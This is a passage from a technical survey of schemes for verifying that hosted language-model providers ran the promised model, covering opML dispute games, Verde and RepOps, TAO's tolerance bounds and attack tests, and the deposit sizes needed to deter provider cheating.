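Suppose a provider and a challenger run the same 1,024-step program, and each saves a digest of the program's complete state after every step. They agree on state 0, which contains the model and the prompt, but disagree on state 1,024, which contains the answer. The provider's run first went wrong at step 700, but neither party knows that yet. In each round, they compare digests at the midpoint of the disputed range. If the digests match, the error came later, and if they differ, it came at or before that step.

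| Round | State compared | Do the digests match? | Range still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | no | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | yes | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | no | 696 to 700 |
| 9 | 698 | yes | 698 to 700 |
| 10 | 699 | yes | 699 to 700 |

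The referee now takes state 699, checks it against the digest that both sides accept, runs step 700 and compares the result with the two claims. It recomputes only one of the 1,024 steps. A dispute over a program of a million steps takes 20 rounds, and one over a program of a billion steps takes 30.

A dishonest provider cannot win by lying during the dispute. A true digest at the midpoint moves the dispute to the later half, and a false one moves it to the earlier half. Either way, the last step starts from a state the honest party has accepted and ends in a claim the referee can refute. Refusing to answer doesn't help either, because a party that misses a deadline loses.

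The game always finds a false step if somebody starts it, so the detection rate d is 1 for any answer that a checker reruns. The false-positive rate f is 0 only if honest runs agree exactly, so any scheme built on the game has to make the arithmetic reproducible.

### A machine that a smart contract can check

Conway and colleagues at Hyper Oracle (later called ORA) developed opML. The provider posts its answer on Ethereum, the provider and any challenger each put down a deposit, and a smart contract settles disputes between them.

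The contract needs steps small enough to recompute, so opML defines a fraud-proof virtual machine, a simulated processor that executes one simple instruction at a time. Its memory holds the program, the prompt, the model and the answer. A Merkle tree with 27 levels and 32-byte leaves covers all 4 GB (2²⁷ × 32 bytes) of this memory. To check one instruction, the contract needs only the leaves that the instruction reads or changes, each with 27 hashes (864 bytes), however large the program is.

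Running a whole model on the simulated processor would be very slow. Hyper Oracle therefore compiles the same source code twice, once for ordinary processors and GPUs and once for the virtual machine. The provider uses the fast version to answer requests, and the parties use the slow version only in a dispute.

The two versions must give identical results. Conway and colleagues achieve this with fixed-point arithmetic, as Lim and Yong do, and with software that performs floating-point arithmetic identically on every machine. If the two versions differed by even one bit, an honest provider could lose a dispute because the contract would accept the virtual machine's result. So f depends on how well the programmers matched the two versions.

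Conway and colleagues expect models to lose little accuracy when converted to fixed point, but Lim and Yong's fixed-point TinyLlama differed noticeably from the original. An opML dispute, like Lim and Yong's proofs, therefore protects only a customer who agreed to use the converted model.

### Why opML needs two phases

The simplest version of opML plays one game over all the instructions of the virtual machine. This fails for large models for two reasons. First, a Llama model with 7 billion weights takes up about 26 GB at four bytes per weight, which does not fit into the virtual machine's 4 GB of memory. Second, the parties need digests of the virtual machine's states, so they have to run the whole model on the simulated processor, which cannot use a GPU. Conway and colleagues say a GPU or parallel processor is tens to hundreds of times as fast as the virtual machine.

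The multi-phase game treats a neural network as a sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. In the first phase, both parties run these operations at full speed on their own hardware and repeatedly halve the sequence until they find the first operation on which they disagree. In the second phase, they run only that operation on the virtual machine and search for the disputed instruction.

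For example, suppose a model has 1,000 operations, each of which compiles to a billion instructions. A single-phase game would take 40 rounds, and both parties would have to run a trillion instructions on the virtual machine. The two-phase game also takes 40 rounds, 10 to find the operation and 30 to find the instruction, but the parties run only a billion instructions on the virtual machine.

The contract also needs proof that the second phase starts from the state both parties accepted in the first. The parties compute a Merkle root over that state and place the root in the virtual machine's input area. The virtual machine uses the root to fetch each piece of data when needed and then discards the piece, so the whole model never has to fit into memory. Building the starting state on Ethereum would cost too much, so opML uses a small zero-knowledge proof to show that the parties built it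 correctly.

The published measurements are early. In *OPML*, the project's first post on an Ethereum research forum, a small network that recognises handwritten digits ran on the virtual machine within 2 seconds, and the whole dispute finished within 2 minutes. Conway and Yao later halved both times in *opML is All You Need*. They also reported a dispute over the 7-billion-weight Llama model that finished within 20 minutes on an ordinary PC without a GPU, but did not give the length of the disputed answer. Hyper Oracle publishes a demonstration of the digit example that anyone can run.

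These tests ran on a local copy of Ethereum, where no other traffic competes for space. A hostile opponent could use up the time limit in every round, so a 40-round game with one minute per reply could add 40 minutes to the time the computation requires. Dishonest challengers can also delay a correct answer by disputing it one after another. If nine of ten checkers did this and each dispute took 20 minutes, the answer would be delayed by three hours, although each challenger would lose its deposit.

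Conway and colleagues suggest shortening the dispute game by comparing several midpoints per round and ending with a zero-knowledge proof that covers many instructions at once. If the proof covered a million instructions (2²⁰) and the parties compared 31 midpoints per round, a billion-instruction dispute (2³⁰) would take 2 rounds instead of 30. They think this could make confirmation almost instant. But this would shorten only the dispute, and checkers would still need time to rerun an answer and object before the contract could treat it as final.

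### How long the challenge window lasts

Published figures for opML's challenge window range from a few seconds to a week. Conway and Yao expected it to be less than ten minutes, and possibly only seconds after optimisation, because a model's answer needs less protection than a ledger of payments. Their 20-minute dispute is compatible with this estimate if the window limits only when a challenge can start. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the window at "typically 7 days".

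Rollups usually have a challenge period of seven days. Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period* gives a default of about 45,818 Ethereum blocks, which is 6.4 days at 12 seconds a block, and a chain's operators can change it. Arbitrum's *BoLD* gives the same 6.4 days for the current dispute system. Other optimistic services use much shorter windows. The price service Chronicle cut its window from 20 minutes to 10 in January 2025 (Buzea, 2025), but it relies on signatures, which take far less work to check than a language model's answer.

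The best-documented case for live model inference is ORA's on-chain AI oracle, a service that lets smart contracts send prompts to a model. ORA's launch post, *OAO*, and Linea's developer guide, *ORA*, both describe the challenge window without giving its length. More importantly, both explain that the service passes the answer to the customer's contract as soon as the provider uploads it, and passes on a corrected answer if a challenge succeeds. A contract that pays out a bet on the first answer would therefore pay before anyone had checked that answer, unless the developer had made the contract wait.

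A person using a chatbot will also read the answer at once, however long the challenge window is, so the window mostly determines how long the host's money stays at risk. If a host serves a million answers a day and its deposit must cover every answer still open to challenge, that is about 7,000 answers with a ten-minute window and 7 million with a seven-day window.

Chan and colleagues try to avoid the wait by running the model in a GPU enclave. The enclave signs a report that lets the customer provisionally accept the answer within a second. A challenge window and occasional zero-knowledge proofs guard against a broken enclave. They report 99% less delay than opML in simulations, but that figure depends on the challenge window they assume for opML.

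Their random checks are also weaker than they first appear. A random draw selects about 1% of batches, and a second draw picks one answer from each. If a batch contains 100 answers, the audit rate q for any one answer is about one in 10,000. Their security argument uses 1% for q, which would be right only if every answer in the batch were false.

### ORA's record as evidence

ORA says in its launch post that opML can run LLaMA 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion "directly on Ethereum". But in the workflow ORA describes, a separate machine runs the model and uploads the result, while Ethereum stores it and settles disputes. Blockworks' *ORA’s on-chain AI oracle is now available on Ethereum mainnet* reported the launch and ORA's plan to expand to four other networks within weeks. Linea's guide lists an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model and Stable Diffusion as available on Linea.

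Developers could send real requests to the service, but the launch post and the guide give no counts of requests, reruns or disputes. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, write that opML's mechanism "has proven effective in practice", citing the number of requests ORA has processed. A large number of requests shows that the service runs, but not that anybody would notice a false answer.

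In opML, a checker who finds nothing wrong normally posts nothing, so a lack of disputes doesn't show how many answers were checked. Suppose the service had answered a million requests without a dispute. If independent checkers reran 3,000 randomly chosen answers and found no mismatch, the cheating share α was probably below 0.1%. But the blockchain would look the same if nobody had rerun any answers, in which case the provider could have cheated on all of them.

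ORA could publish how many answers independent checkers reran. It could also deliberately post a few false answers, without warning the checkers, and count how many objections arrived in time. Both measurements would provide information that the absence of recorded attacks does not.

### Verde and disputes over operators

A smart contract can recompute only very small steps, but an ordinary computer can recompute a whole matrix multiplication. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) uses this to simplify the dispute game. Most of the team works at Gensyn, which builds a network for running machine learning on other people's computers. A customer gives the same task to two or more providers and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, a referee, who may be the customer, determines which one is wrong.

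The first phase finds the step where the runs diverge. For inference, a natural step is one pass through the model, which produces one token. Verde has each provider send many hashes at once instead of repeatedly halving the range, because this is faster than waiting for many replies. For a 300-token answer, each provider could send all 300 hashes in less than 10 kB, and the referee could find the first mismatch immediately.

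Training runs can take many thousands of steps, and saving every state would take too much storage, so the providers save a limited number of checkpoints and rerun only the disputed stretch. With 20 checkpoints at each level, they repeat less than 6% of the training in a dispute and need a few hundred gigabytes of storage for an 8-billion-weight model. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1% but need several terabytes.

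In the second phase, the providers describe the disputed step as a graph of operators. Each operator's record contains its type, its connections to other operators, and hashes of the data going in and coming out. The referee first checks that the list of records matches the root from the first phase, so that neither provider can change its account of the run. It then finds the first record on which the providers differ and handles the dispute according to the kind of difference:

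- If the type of operator or its connections differ, the referee compares both versions with the model that the customer specified.
- If the input hashes differ, the referee checks where the input came from. A weight must have a Merkle proof linking it to the agreed starting weights, and an intermediate result must match the output of an earlier operator that both providers accept.
- If only the output hashes differ, the referee gets the inputs and recomputes the operator.

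The referee can therefore catch many substitutions without doing any of the model's arithmetic. A smaller model will usually have a different graph. A provider that serves a 4-bit copy and records its weights truthfully will fail the Merkle proof at the first operator that uses them. If it records the correct weights but computes with the 4-bit ones, the referee will have to recompute the disputed operator to find that the output is wrong. Even then, Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources the model needs. The referee can also split a large matrix multiplication into pieces of a few dozen megabytes.

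If the providers initially compare only the text, a cheaper copy that happens to produce the same text will not cause a dispute. Karvonen and colleagues found 92% token agreement for a 4-bit Llama. If each token matched independently at that rate, a ten-token answer would match completely about 43% of the time, and a 300-token answer almost never. Comparing hashes of the logits as well would expose the cheaper copy even on short answers.

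### Making GPUs agree with RepOps

Verde requires honest runs to agree to the last bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations. In a matrix multiplication, each number in the result is a sum of products. These sums are independent, so a GPU can compute them in any order or in parallel, but RepOps always adds the products within each sum in the same order.

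This gives every machine the same result, though not a more accurate one. The library also replaces functions such as exponentials and cosines, which chips from different makers compute in slightly different ways.

Fixing the order leaves part of the GPU's capacity unused. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with the standard routines for Nvidia GPUs, running both at 32 bits per number. The table shows the extra running time.

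| Model | GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4, 16 GB | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama 1B | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama 1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama 8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The paper's overhead figures for matrix multiplication alone are inconsistent. The introduction puts the extra time for large matrices below 30%, a later passage gives 30–60%, and the measurements show about 35% on a T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. The overheads for whole models are a better guide to the cost of serving.

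Llama 8B takes about twice as long with RepOps, and Verde needs two providers to run it, so the total is about four times the computation of one ordinary run. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* suggests reducing this for inference by having one provider write the answer and the other check it in a single pass, as the auditors in TOPLOC and Token-DiFR do. If that pass takes a quarter as much computation as generation, the total falls to about 2.5 times. Fixing the order of additions should help here as well, because each sum then gives the same result whether the GPU processes one token or three hundred at a time.

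These tests differ from normal commercial hosting in two ways. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, because different GPUs follow the common standard for 32-bit arithmetic more consistently than the one for 16-bit. Hosts usually serve at 16 bits or fewer, which is faster, so the overhead compared with a normal service is probably higher than the table shows. RepOps guarantees identical results only if each provider runs the model on a single GPU, but large models need several.

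Gensyn has since put Verde and RepOps into Judge, a system in which a language model evaluates evidence and issues a decision. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes its first use, a game in which other models bet on the answers to reasoning problems as clues appear, and Judge settles the bets. Judge also uses additional deterministic GPU routines and a compiler that traces each operation back to the original model, so that parties to a dispute can refer to the same operators on different machines. Gensyn has not published how many tasks or disputes Judge has handled, so its deployment, like ORA's, gives no estimate of how often a false result would go unnoticed.

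### Other ways to get identical results

Arun and colleagues credit Microsoft's RepDL library (2023) with the idea of controlling the order of operations, which they extended to Llama models. They also compare RepOps with Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's (2024) method for training, which computes in higher precision and then rounds. When a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that two machines might round it differently, the provider records which way it rounded, and the checker follows the record. This method takes 1.2 to 1.4 times the ordinary running time for GPT-2, a smaller slowdown than RepOps causes for Llama 1B, but it produces 18 MB of rounding records per training step. It also assumes that the errors stay within the extra digits, which nobody can guarantee.

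The special kernels discussed in connection with Thinking Machines Lab would be enough for two providers with the same type of GPU to settle a dispute by exact recomputation. RepOps aims to produce identical results across different types of GPU as well.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* suggests disclosing the factors that affect rounding, which would avoid the running time that RepOps adds. But the checker would need a setup that can reproduce those factors, and Verde's referee would need one too, even to recompute a single disputed operator.

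Even with the arithmetic fixed, other requests in a batch can affect the output of a mixture-of-experts model. Two providers would have to agree on the batch or make the routing independent of it. Otherwise, Verde could identify an honest provider as dishonest.

TAO accepts small differences between honest machines instead, at the price of a tolerance in which a cheat might hide.

### One honest checker who has all the data

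Conway and colleagues prove that opML accepts only correct results if at least one honest party checks every claim and can always reach the contract. They compare this assumption with that of an honest majority. If each of m checkers is independently dishonest with probability p, at least one is honest with probability 1 − p^m. With ten checkers and p = 50%, this probability is 99.9%.

That calculation assumes that the checkers are independent and that every honest checker reruns every answer. If ten honest checkers instead each rerun a random 10% of the answers, the chance that at least one of them reruns a given answer, which is the audit rate q, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A provider that alters one chosen answer would then escape detection about a third of the time. A single checker that reran every answer would do the same total work and miss none. Whether anyone would pay for this work, and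 whether checkers would do it honestly, depends on rewards and penalties.

Shared causes of failure weaken the guarantee further. If there is a 5% chance that all ten checkers are offline at once, for instance because they rent machines from the same data centre, the chance of having an honest checker online cannot exceed 95%, even if more join from that data centre. Arun and colleagues mention the same risk for Verde. A shared bug can have a similar effect. If two honest providers both used the version of vLLM that dropped Kimi's formatting setting, they could return the same wrong answer, and no dispute would start.

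In Verde, only the assigned providers run the task. If a network assigns two machines at random to each task and one attacker controls 20% of the machines, the attacker will control both in about 4% of tasks, and any false answer they agree on will be accepted. A third provider reduces this to 0.8% but adds another full run. opML lets anyone object, so an attacker cannot exclude outsiders by controlling the assigned machines, but there may be no outsider checking. The providers in Verde also need to commit to their answers before seeing each other's. Otherwise, a lazy provider could copy the first answer, and the customer would pay twice for one computation.

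A checker who is willing to rerun the computation also needs the data. A reader of Conway and Yao's post described an attack in which a provider posts a false answer and a Merkle root but keeps the input secret. Without the input, nobody can show that the answer is wrong, so it becomes final when the window closes. The reader suggested letting checkers demand the data before then. Conway and Yao replied that opML relies on all checkers having access to the input and the model. Small inputs can go directly onto the blockchain, but Conway and Yao said they were still looking for an efficient way to make large ones available.

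Few customers of a hosted language model would want to publish their prompts. Conway and Yao acknowledge that opML gives less privacy than zero-knowledge proofs because every checker must see the data. Chan and colleagues point out that a dispute can also expose prompts and intermediate values.

When the weights are secret, only checkers the model's maker approves can rerun the model, so the guarantee depends on at least one of these few checkers being honest, independent and willing to recompute the answer in question.

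## Settling a dispute when honest machines differ slightly with TAO

Exact recomputation works only if honest machines produce the same bits. RepOps ensures that they do, but it roughly doubles the running time of Llama 8B. TAO, which Yao and colleagues presented at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, lets providers keep the chip makers' standard routines. It accepts an output if rounding differences between honest machines could explain its distance from a recomputed one.

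### Why halving the run fails

In the earlier example, a run of 1,024 steps goes wrong at step 700. If the provider and the challenger use different types of GPU, their results could first differ at step 3, in the last digits, although both computed that step honestly. Every digest from then on would differ, so the halving procedure would end at step 3 and the referee would never examine step 700. If the referee recomputed step 3 on a third type of machine, its result might match neither party's.

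The parties could compare the numbers themselves and ignore small differences, but they would need to know how large a difference to allow. One tolerance for the whole model would be too tight for some operators and too loose for others, because a long sum rounds more than a single addition, and activations, logits and probabilities have different scales. By the middle of a run, honest machines are also working from slightly different inputs, so earlier differences add to new ones. TAO therefore sets separate limits for each operator, and its dispute game ends with a comparison that starts from identical inputs. This is possible because, as Allen and colleagues observe, differences between honest machines are regular enough at the operator level to measure in advance.

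### A worst-case bound for one operator

A computer that adds or multiplies two numbers rounds the exact result to one it can store. TAO assumes the hardware follows the IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic, under which each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where the relative error δ lies between −u and u. For 32-bit numbers (FP32), u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

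Adding x₁, x₂ and x₃ from left to right gives ((x₁ + x₂)(1 + δ₁) + x₃)(1 + δ₂). The first two numbers pick up both rounding factors and the third picks up only one. In a sum of n numbers, no term goes through more than n − 1 roundings, whatever the order, and a product of n − 1 such factors differs from 1 by at most

γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

The computed sum therefore lies within γ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) of the exact one. For 4,096 numbers with an average size of 1, γ is about 0.00024 and the bound is about 1.0. If the numbers have random signs, the exact sum is typically around 64, and an honest run would usually differ from it by roughly 0.0001.

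The bound is so loose because it assumes that every rounding error shifts the sum in the same direction. A probabilistic version treats the errors as independent and centred on zero, which replaces γ with about 4u√(n − 1) and lowers the bound in the example from 1.0 to 0.06. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation Algorithms* (2021) derives both kinds of bound for general orders of summation.

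The probabilistic bound holds with a probability of at least 99.93% for each sum, but an operator may compute thousands of sums, so an honest result could occasionally exceed it. Replacing the 4 in the bound with an 8 would cut the chance of this to less than one in ten trillion per sum, but would also double the deviation a cheat could introduce undetected. Both bounds also measure the distance from the exact sum, whereas TAO compares two rounded sums. In principle, two honest results on opposite sides of the exact value could therefore differ by twice the bound, but real rounding errors are so much smaller that this hardly matters in practice.

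Yao and colleagues wrote similar rules for about 35 other common operators. In an operator with several steps, such as softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, the rules carry each step's error into the next. They don't carry error from one operator to the next, because the bound would grow too large to be useful over a deep model.

### An empirical limit measured on four GPUs

The second limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs using four types of Nvidia GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared every operator's output on each pair of GPUs. An output contains many numbers, so they recorded percentiles of the differences (the 5th, the 10th and so on, up to the maximum). For each percentile, they took the highest value across all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by three.

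A profile is harder to evade than a single maximum. Suppose an operator's limits are 10⁻⁶ for the median difference and 10⁻⁵ for the largest. A provider that shifts every number by 5 × 10⁻⁶ stays below the maximum but exceeds the median limit.

In BERT-large, a text classifier, the average difference between honest machines was at most 10⁻⁶ for 80% of operators, while the theoretical errors were mostly around 10⁻³. In Qwen3-8B, the empirical errors were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and the theoretical errors between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The empirical limits are thus 100 to 1,000 times tighter for these two models. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, both kinds of error were around 10⁻⁵.

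Fifty inputs is a small sample for a limit that depends on the largest value seen. If the limit were the highest difference among 50 inputs, a new input of the same kind could exceed it up to 2% of the time, so the threefold widening has to cover those cases. Yao and colleagues checked that their profiles were stable by leaving out single inputs and by tracking how the estimates changed as they added inputs. For most operators, the changes were within a few per cent. But these checks track the median over inputs, which stabilizes with far fewer inputs than the maximum.

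### From the commitment to a ruling on one operator

In phase 0, before the service opens, the model's owner publishes the empirical limits and Merkle roots for the weights and the list of operators, so nobody can change the limits during a dispute. In phase 1, the provider runs the model and posts a hash that covers both roots, the input, the output, and details such as the GPU type, the software versions and the length of the challenge window. A coordinator records the hash, holds the deposits and enforces deadlines. The prototype's coordinator is a smart contract on an Ethereum test network, but a trusted company could do the same job. If nobody objects in time, the coordinator pays the provider.

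Phase 2 begins when a challenger reruns the model and gets an output outside the empirical limits. The provider divides the list of operators into N consecutive slices and posts hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first one whose output is outside the limits. This means it accepts the earlier slices, including any small differences in them, and agrees to use the provider's values as the input to the disputed slice. The provider then divides that slice into N smaller ones, and the process repeats. With 1,000 operators and N = 10, three rounds reduce the dispute to 100 operators, then 10, then one.

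The parties now agree on the input to that operator, so differences from earlier operators can't affect the comparison. Reaching this agreement takes more data than an exact dispute game, because a hash can't show whether two numbers are close. The challenger needs the actual values at the edges of each slice and checks them against the posted hashes. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, a 500-token text has about 8 MB of FP32 values at one edge. The dispute times that Yao and colleagues report don't include network delays.

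In phase 3, the challenger recomputes the last operator and compares the difference with the theoretical bound. There are two possible routes:

- If any number exceeds the bound, the provider must prove to the coordinator that its output lies within the bound of a reference computation. If it cannot, it loses the dispute. No vote is necessary.
- If every number is within the bound, the challenger calls a committee. Each member reruns the operator and checks the result against the empirical limits, and the majority decides.

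The check against the theoretical bound should usually settle disputes over a model swap or undeclared quantization, because Yao and colleagues expect such changes to fall far outside the bound. A careful cheating provider that knows the bound will keep its changes inside it, so the committee has to decide those cases.

Yao and colleagues assume that most of the committee is honest. If 20% of the pool of possible members is dishonest and the coordinator draws them at random, a committee of five has a dishonest majority about 6% of the time, and a committee of fifteen about 0.4%. If 40% of the pool is dishonest, a committee of fifteen has a dishonest majority 21% of the time. Rerunning one operator takes little computing power, so a larger committee is practical. The members also need the operator's inputs, which somebody must store and send to them.

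### What a dispute costs

At N = 2, disputes took 11 steps for BERT-large and ResNet-152, 12 for the image generator Stable Diffusion and 13 for Qwen3-8B. The challenger's computation during the dispute was 0.39 to 1.24 times that of one full run of the model. Each round covers about half as much of the model as the one before, so the rounds add up to about one run (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …). The range is wide because some operators need far more arithmetic than others. These figures exclude the first rerun, in which the challenger found the discrepancy.

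Using more slices per round reduces the number of rounds. For BERT-large, a dispute took about 11 rounds at N = 2 and about 3 at N = 12 and above. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 slices. Beyond about six, the dispute gets hardly any faster, because the first round has the largest slices to run and takes most of the time.

Posting the commitment uses about 226,000 gas per answer, and a dispute at N = 2 uses about 2 million. Each additional round adds about 89,000 gas.

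These figures are for a single pass through the model, the only case Yao and colleagues tested. The Qwen3-8B run took 485 billion operations, which corresponds to a text of roughly 30 tokens at about two operations per weight per token. For generated answers, they propose finding the first wrong token step before searching inside it. With a 300-token answer and N = 2, this would add nine rounds and about 0.8 million gas.

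TAO slowed Qwen3-8B by about 0.3% in ordinary service because it uses settings that make the GPU routines repeatable. Yao and colleagues measured this slowdown against the same model without those settings. Their tests used FP32. A host that moved Qwen3-8B from the usual 16 bits to 32 would need about 32 GB for the weights instead of 16 GB, and would generate more slowly.

### Trying to forge an answer within the limits

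The dispute game checks operators one at a time, so a provider could add an error to every operator, each small enough to pass, and let the errors add up to a different answer. A challenger would see that the final output was wrong but might find no single operator that fails the check.

Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker that knows the input, the limits and the rules of the dispute game. The attacker makes small changes to the operators' outputs to push a chosen wrong answer into first place, guided by gradients, which measure how each change would affect the final scores. After each adjustment, it trims the changes to stay within the limits. The answer was a class label for BERT-large and ResNet-152 and one next token for Qwen3-8B. The attack had 1,250 targets under the empirical limits and 2,500 under the theoretical bounds. The table gives the share of targets the attacker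 reached. Ranges cover five groups of targets, from the closest to the original answer to the furthest.

| Model | Empirical limits | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 15–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | up to 2.4% | 6–13% |

The true worst-case bound is therefore useless as a defence for BERT-large and weak for Qwen3-8B. The often-quoted 2.4% attack success rate is for the probabilistic bound, and it fell to 0.6% when Yao and colleagues halved that bound. Under the empirical limits, no attack succeeded at one, two or three times the base width.

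The zero for Qwen3-8B is weaker evidence than it appears because of how Yao and colleagues chose the targets. For each input, they ranked the other tokens by how far their logits trailed the winning token's, divided the ranking into fifths and picked one token at random from each. Qwen3's vocabulary has over 150,000 tokens, so even the closest fifth contains about 30,000, and a random pick from it will almost never be the runner-up. The reported figures confirm this. In the closest fifth, the failed attacks closed the gap by an average of 0.77, or 4.2%, so the typical gap was about 18.

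Gaps between likely tokens are much smaller. In the "The sky is" example, "grey" trailed "blue" by 0.8. An attack that moves a gap by 0.77 would nearly close this one, and the average movement at three times the width, 2.05, would be more than enough. The gap between two likely tokens may be harder to move than the gap between a likely and an unlikely one, so these averages might not apply. But a provider that wants to change an answer can choose any of its 300 tokens, including one where the top two candidates are almost tied and the provider prefers the second. A test that targets the runner-up at every position would show how often this works.

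Preparing such a forgery takes many forward and backward passes through the model while the customer waits. Yao and colleagues argue that this would cost far more than the fee for the answer. Their argument fails if the provider also earns money from the altered answer, for example by steering an advertisement, which is one of their examples of tampering.

Honest providers can also disagree on near-ties, because a tolerated difference in the logits can change which token the model picks. Yao and colleagues suggest publishing a rule in advance that chooses among near-ties in a fixed way, and they say honest runs would then agree. But honest machines can still disagree near the rule's threshold. If tokens count as tied when their logits are within 0.01, one machine may compute a gap of 0.00999 and apply the rule while another computes 0.01001 and doesn't. In FP32 this should be very rare. Mixture-of-experts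 models make similar choices when they route tokens, but Yao and colleagues didn't test any.

### Sixteen-bit models

Yao and colleagues devised all of these attacks themselves, but tests by Jin and colleagues, which found that changes could hide within a BF16 tolerance, are also relevant to TAO. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model's activations that would alter its output. In FP32, even that change was orders of magnitude larger than honest rounding errors in every configuration. They also think a provider would rarely have time to compute such a change during a live request, but they treat this as only a practical obstacle and recommend FP32 as the minimum.

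This result supports TAO as tested but casts doubt on it for ordinary hosting. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Nvidia GPUs multiply BF16 matrices by adding up the products in FP32 and then rounding each result to 16 bits. That rounding alone can change a number by up to 0.4%, compared with 0.000006% in FP32. An empirical limit calibrated in BF16 would have to allow for this error, and TAO would need new attack tests in BF16.

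### False alarms and software updates

TAO raised no disputes in 1,000 honest runs, which shows only that its false-positive rate is probably below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no disputes in 1,000 runs. With 3,000 audits a day, that rate would mean nine disputes a day against an honest provider, which could lose its deposit in any of them if the committee's results also fell outside the limits.

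The test inputs came from standard datasets, and those for Qwen3-8B were web text. A host also receives code, tables and many languages, and it runs several customers' requests at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that changing the batch size usually changed the results for a request. When the model was only reading a text, this effect disappeared for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

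Software updates are a larger risk. In the same experiments, major updates to the GPU libraries shifted a model's activations by 1–5%. Those experiments covered models stored in 16 bits or fewer, so the shift in FP32 may be smaller, but an honest host that updates its software before anyone has recalibrated the limits could still face disputes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the service list the permitted GPUs and software versions, and update the limits when a new GPU or software version causes harmless disputes.

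Any fixed tolerance also gives a dishonest provider a small allowance that it can use on every answer. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), on checking a GPU's training steps inside an enclave, proposes recording each tolerated deviation in a ledger against a fixed budget. Random checks then limit the total deviation over a training run. An auditor could adapt this to hosted inference by adding up how much of the allowance the provider uses across the audited answers. Honest rounding would use a small, fairly steady share, and a provider that was always close to the limit would stand out.

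Another way to remove the allowance is to reproduce the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* presents a CPU program that predicts every bit that several types of Nvidia GPU produce, including for a complete pass through a 4-billion-weight model. A TAO provider already commits to its GPU type and software versions, and would need to add the batch size, which is one number per pass. The referee could then recompute the disputed operator exactly, without a committee or a tolerance. Someone would have to extend the program to each new chip and library version, much as TAO's limits need recalibrating.

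## Penalties for providers and pay for auditors in Proof of Sampling and VeriLLM

TAO and the other schemes work only if cheating costs the provider more than it saves and somebody finds it worthwhile to check. A design can meet one of these conditions while undermining the other.

### How large the penalty must be

Suppose an honest answer costs the provider 1 cent to compute and a cheaper model would cut this to 0.4 cents, so cheating on one answer saves 0.6 cents. An auditor checks the answer with probability q and detects the cheat with probability d, and the provider then pays the penalty S. Its average loss is qdS, so a provider that cares only about profit stays honest if

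S > saving/(qd).

If auditors check one answer in twenty with a perfect test, qd is 5% and S must exceed 12 cents. If they check 3,000 of every million answers with the lowest detection rate that Guo and colleagues measured, q is 0.3%, d is 1.3%, and S must exceed about $154.

This penalty has to apply to every flagged answer. A provider that cheated on a million answers in a day would save $6,000 and collect 39 flags on average, which would cost it about the same amount at $154 each. If it had deposited only $154, it would lose that once and keep the rest of its savings. The deposit therefore has to cover all the flags that could build up before the auditor can stop the service.

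The condition also depends on how much the provider gains by cheating. If an advertiser paid it $100 to alter one answer, S would have to exceed $2,000 at a 5% chance of detection and about $2.6 million with the weak check.

### Companies that post no deposit

An ordinary hosting company usually posts no deposit that an auditor could take, so the customer has to rely on refunds, contract damages and the threat of leaving.

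A refund for the flagged answer is far too small. If the company charges 1.5 cents, a 5% chance of repaying it costs 0.075 cents on average, an eighth of the 0.6 cents saved. A contract could promise to refund the whole month's bill, which would exceed $154 for anyone who buys more than about 10,000 answers a month. Damages could be larger, but courts generally award them for a loss, and a customer who received a slightly worse paragraph would struggle to quantify the loss.

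Reputation can be a stronger deterrent, because one exposure may cost a company its future profits. Zhang and Wang (2024) suggest in *Proof of Sampling* that people trust established companies such as OpenAI largely because those companies have a reputation to protect. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of a million daily answers and saves $600 a day. The daily alarm that Guo and colleagues designed would go off on about 55% of days, so the provider could expect to save roughly $1,100 before the first alarm. If it cheated on 1% of answers, the pooled monthly alarm would usually catch it within a month or two, after it had saved about $2,000. Any company whose customers are worth more than these savings has a good reason to stay honest.

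This argument assumes that an auditor will publish the alarm and that customers will believe it. A provider can blame a bug, and the Kimi K2 episode showed that this excuse is sometimes true. A deposit has an advantage here because somebody has to decide whether the provider keeps it.

### A correction to TAO's condition

Yao and colleagues extend the deterrence condition to wrongful convictions. In their model, q is the chance that an answer comes under review, through either a random audit or a voluntary challenge. They set a cheating provider's average loss at qdS and an honest provider's at fS, so honesty pays better if

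S > saving/(qd − f).

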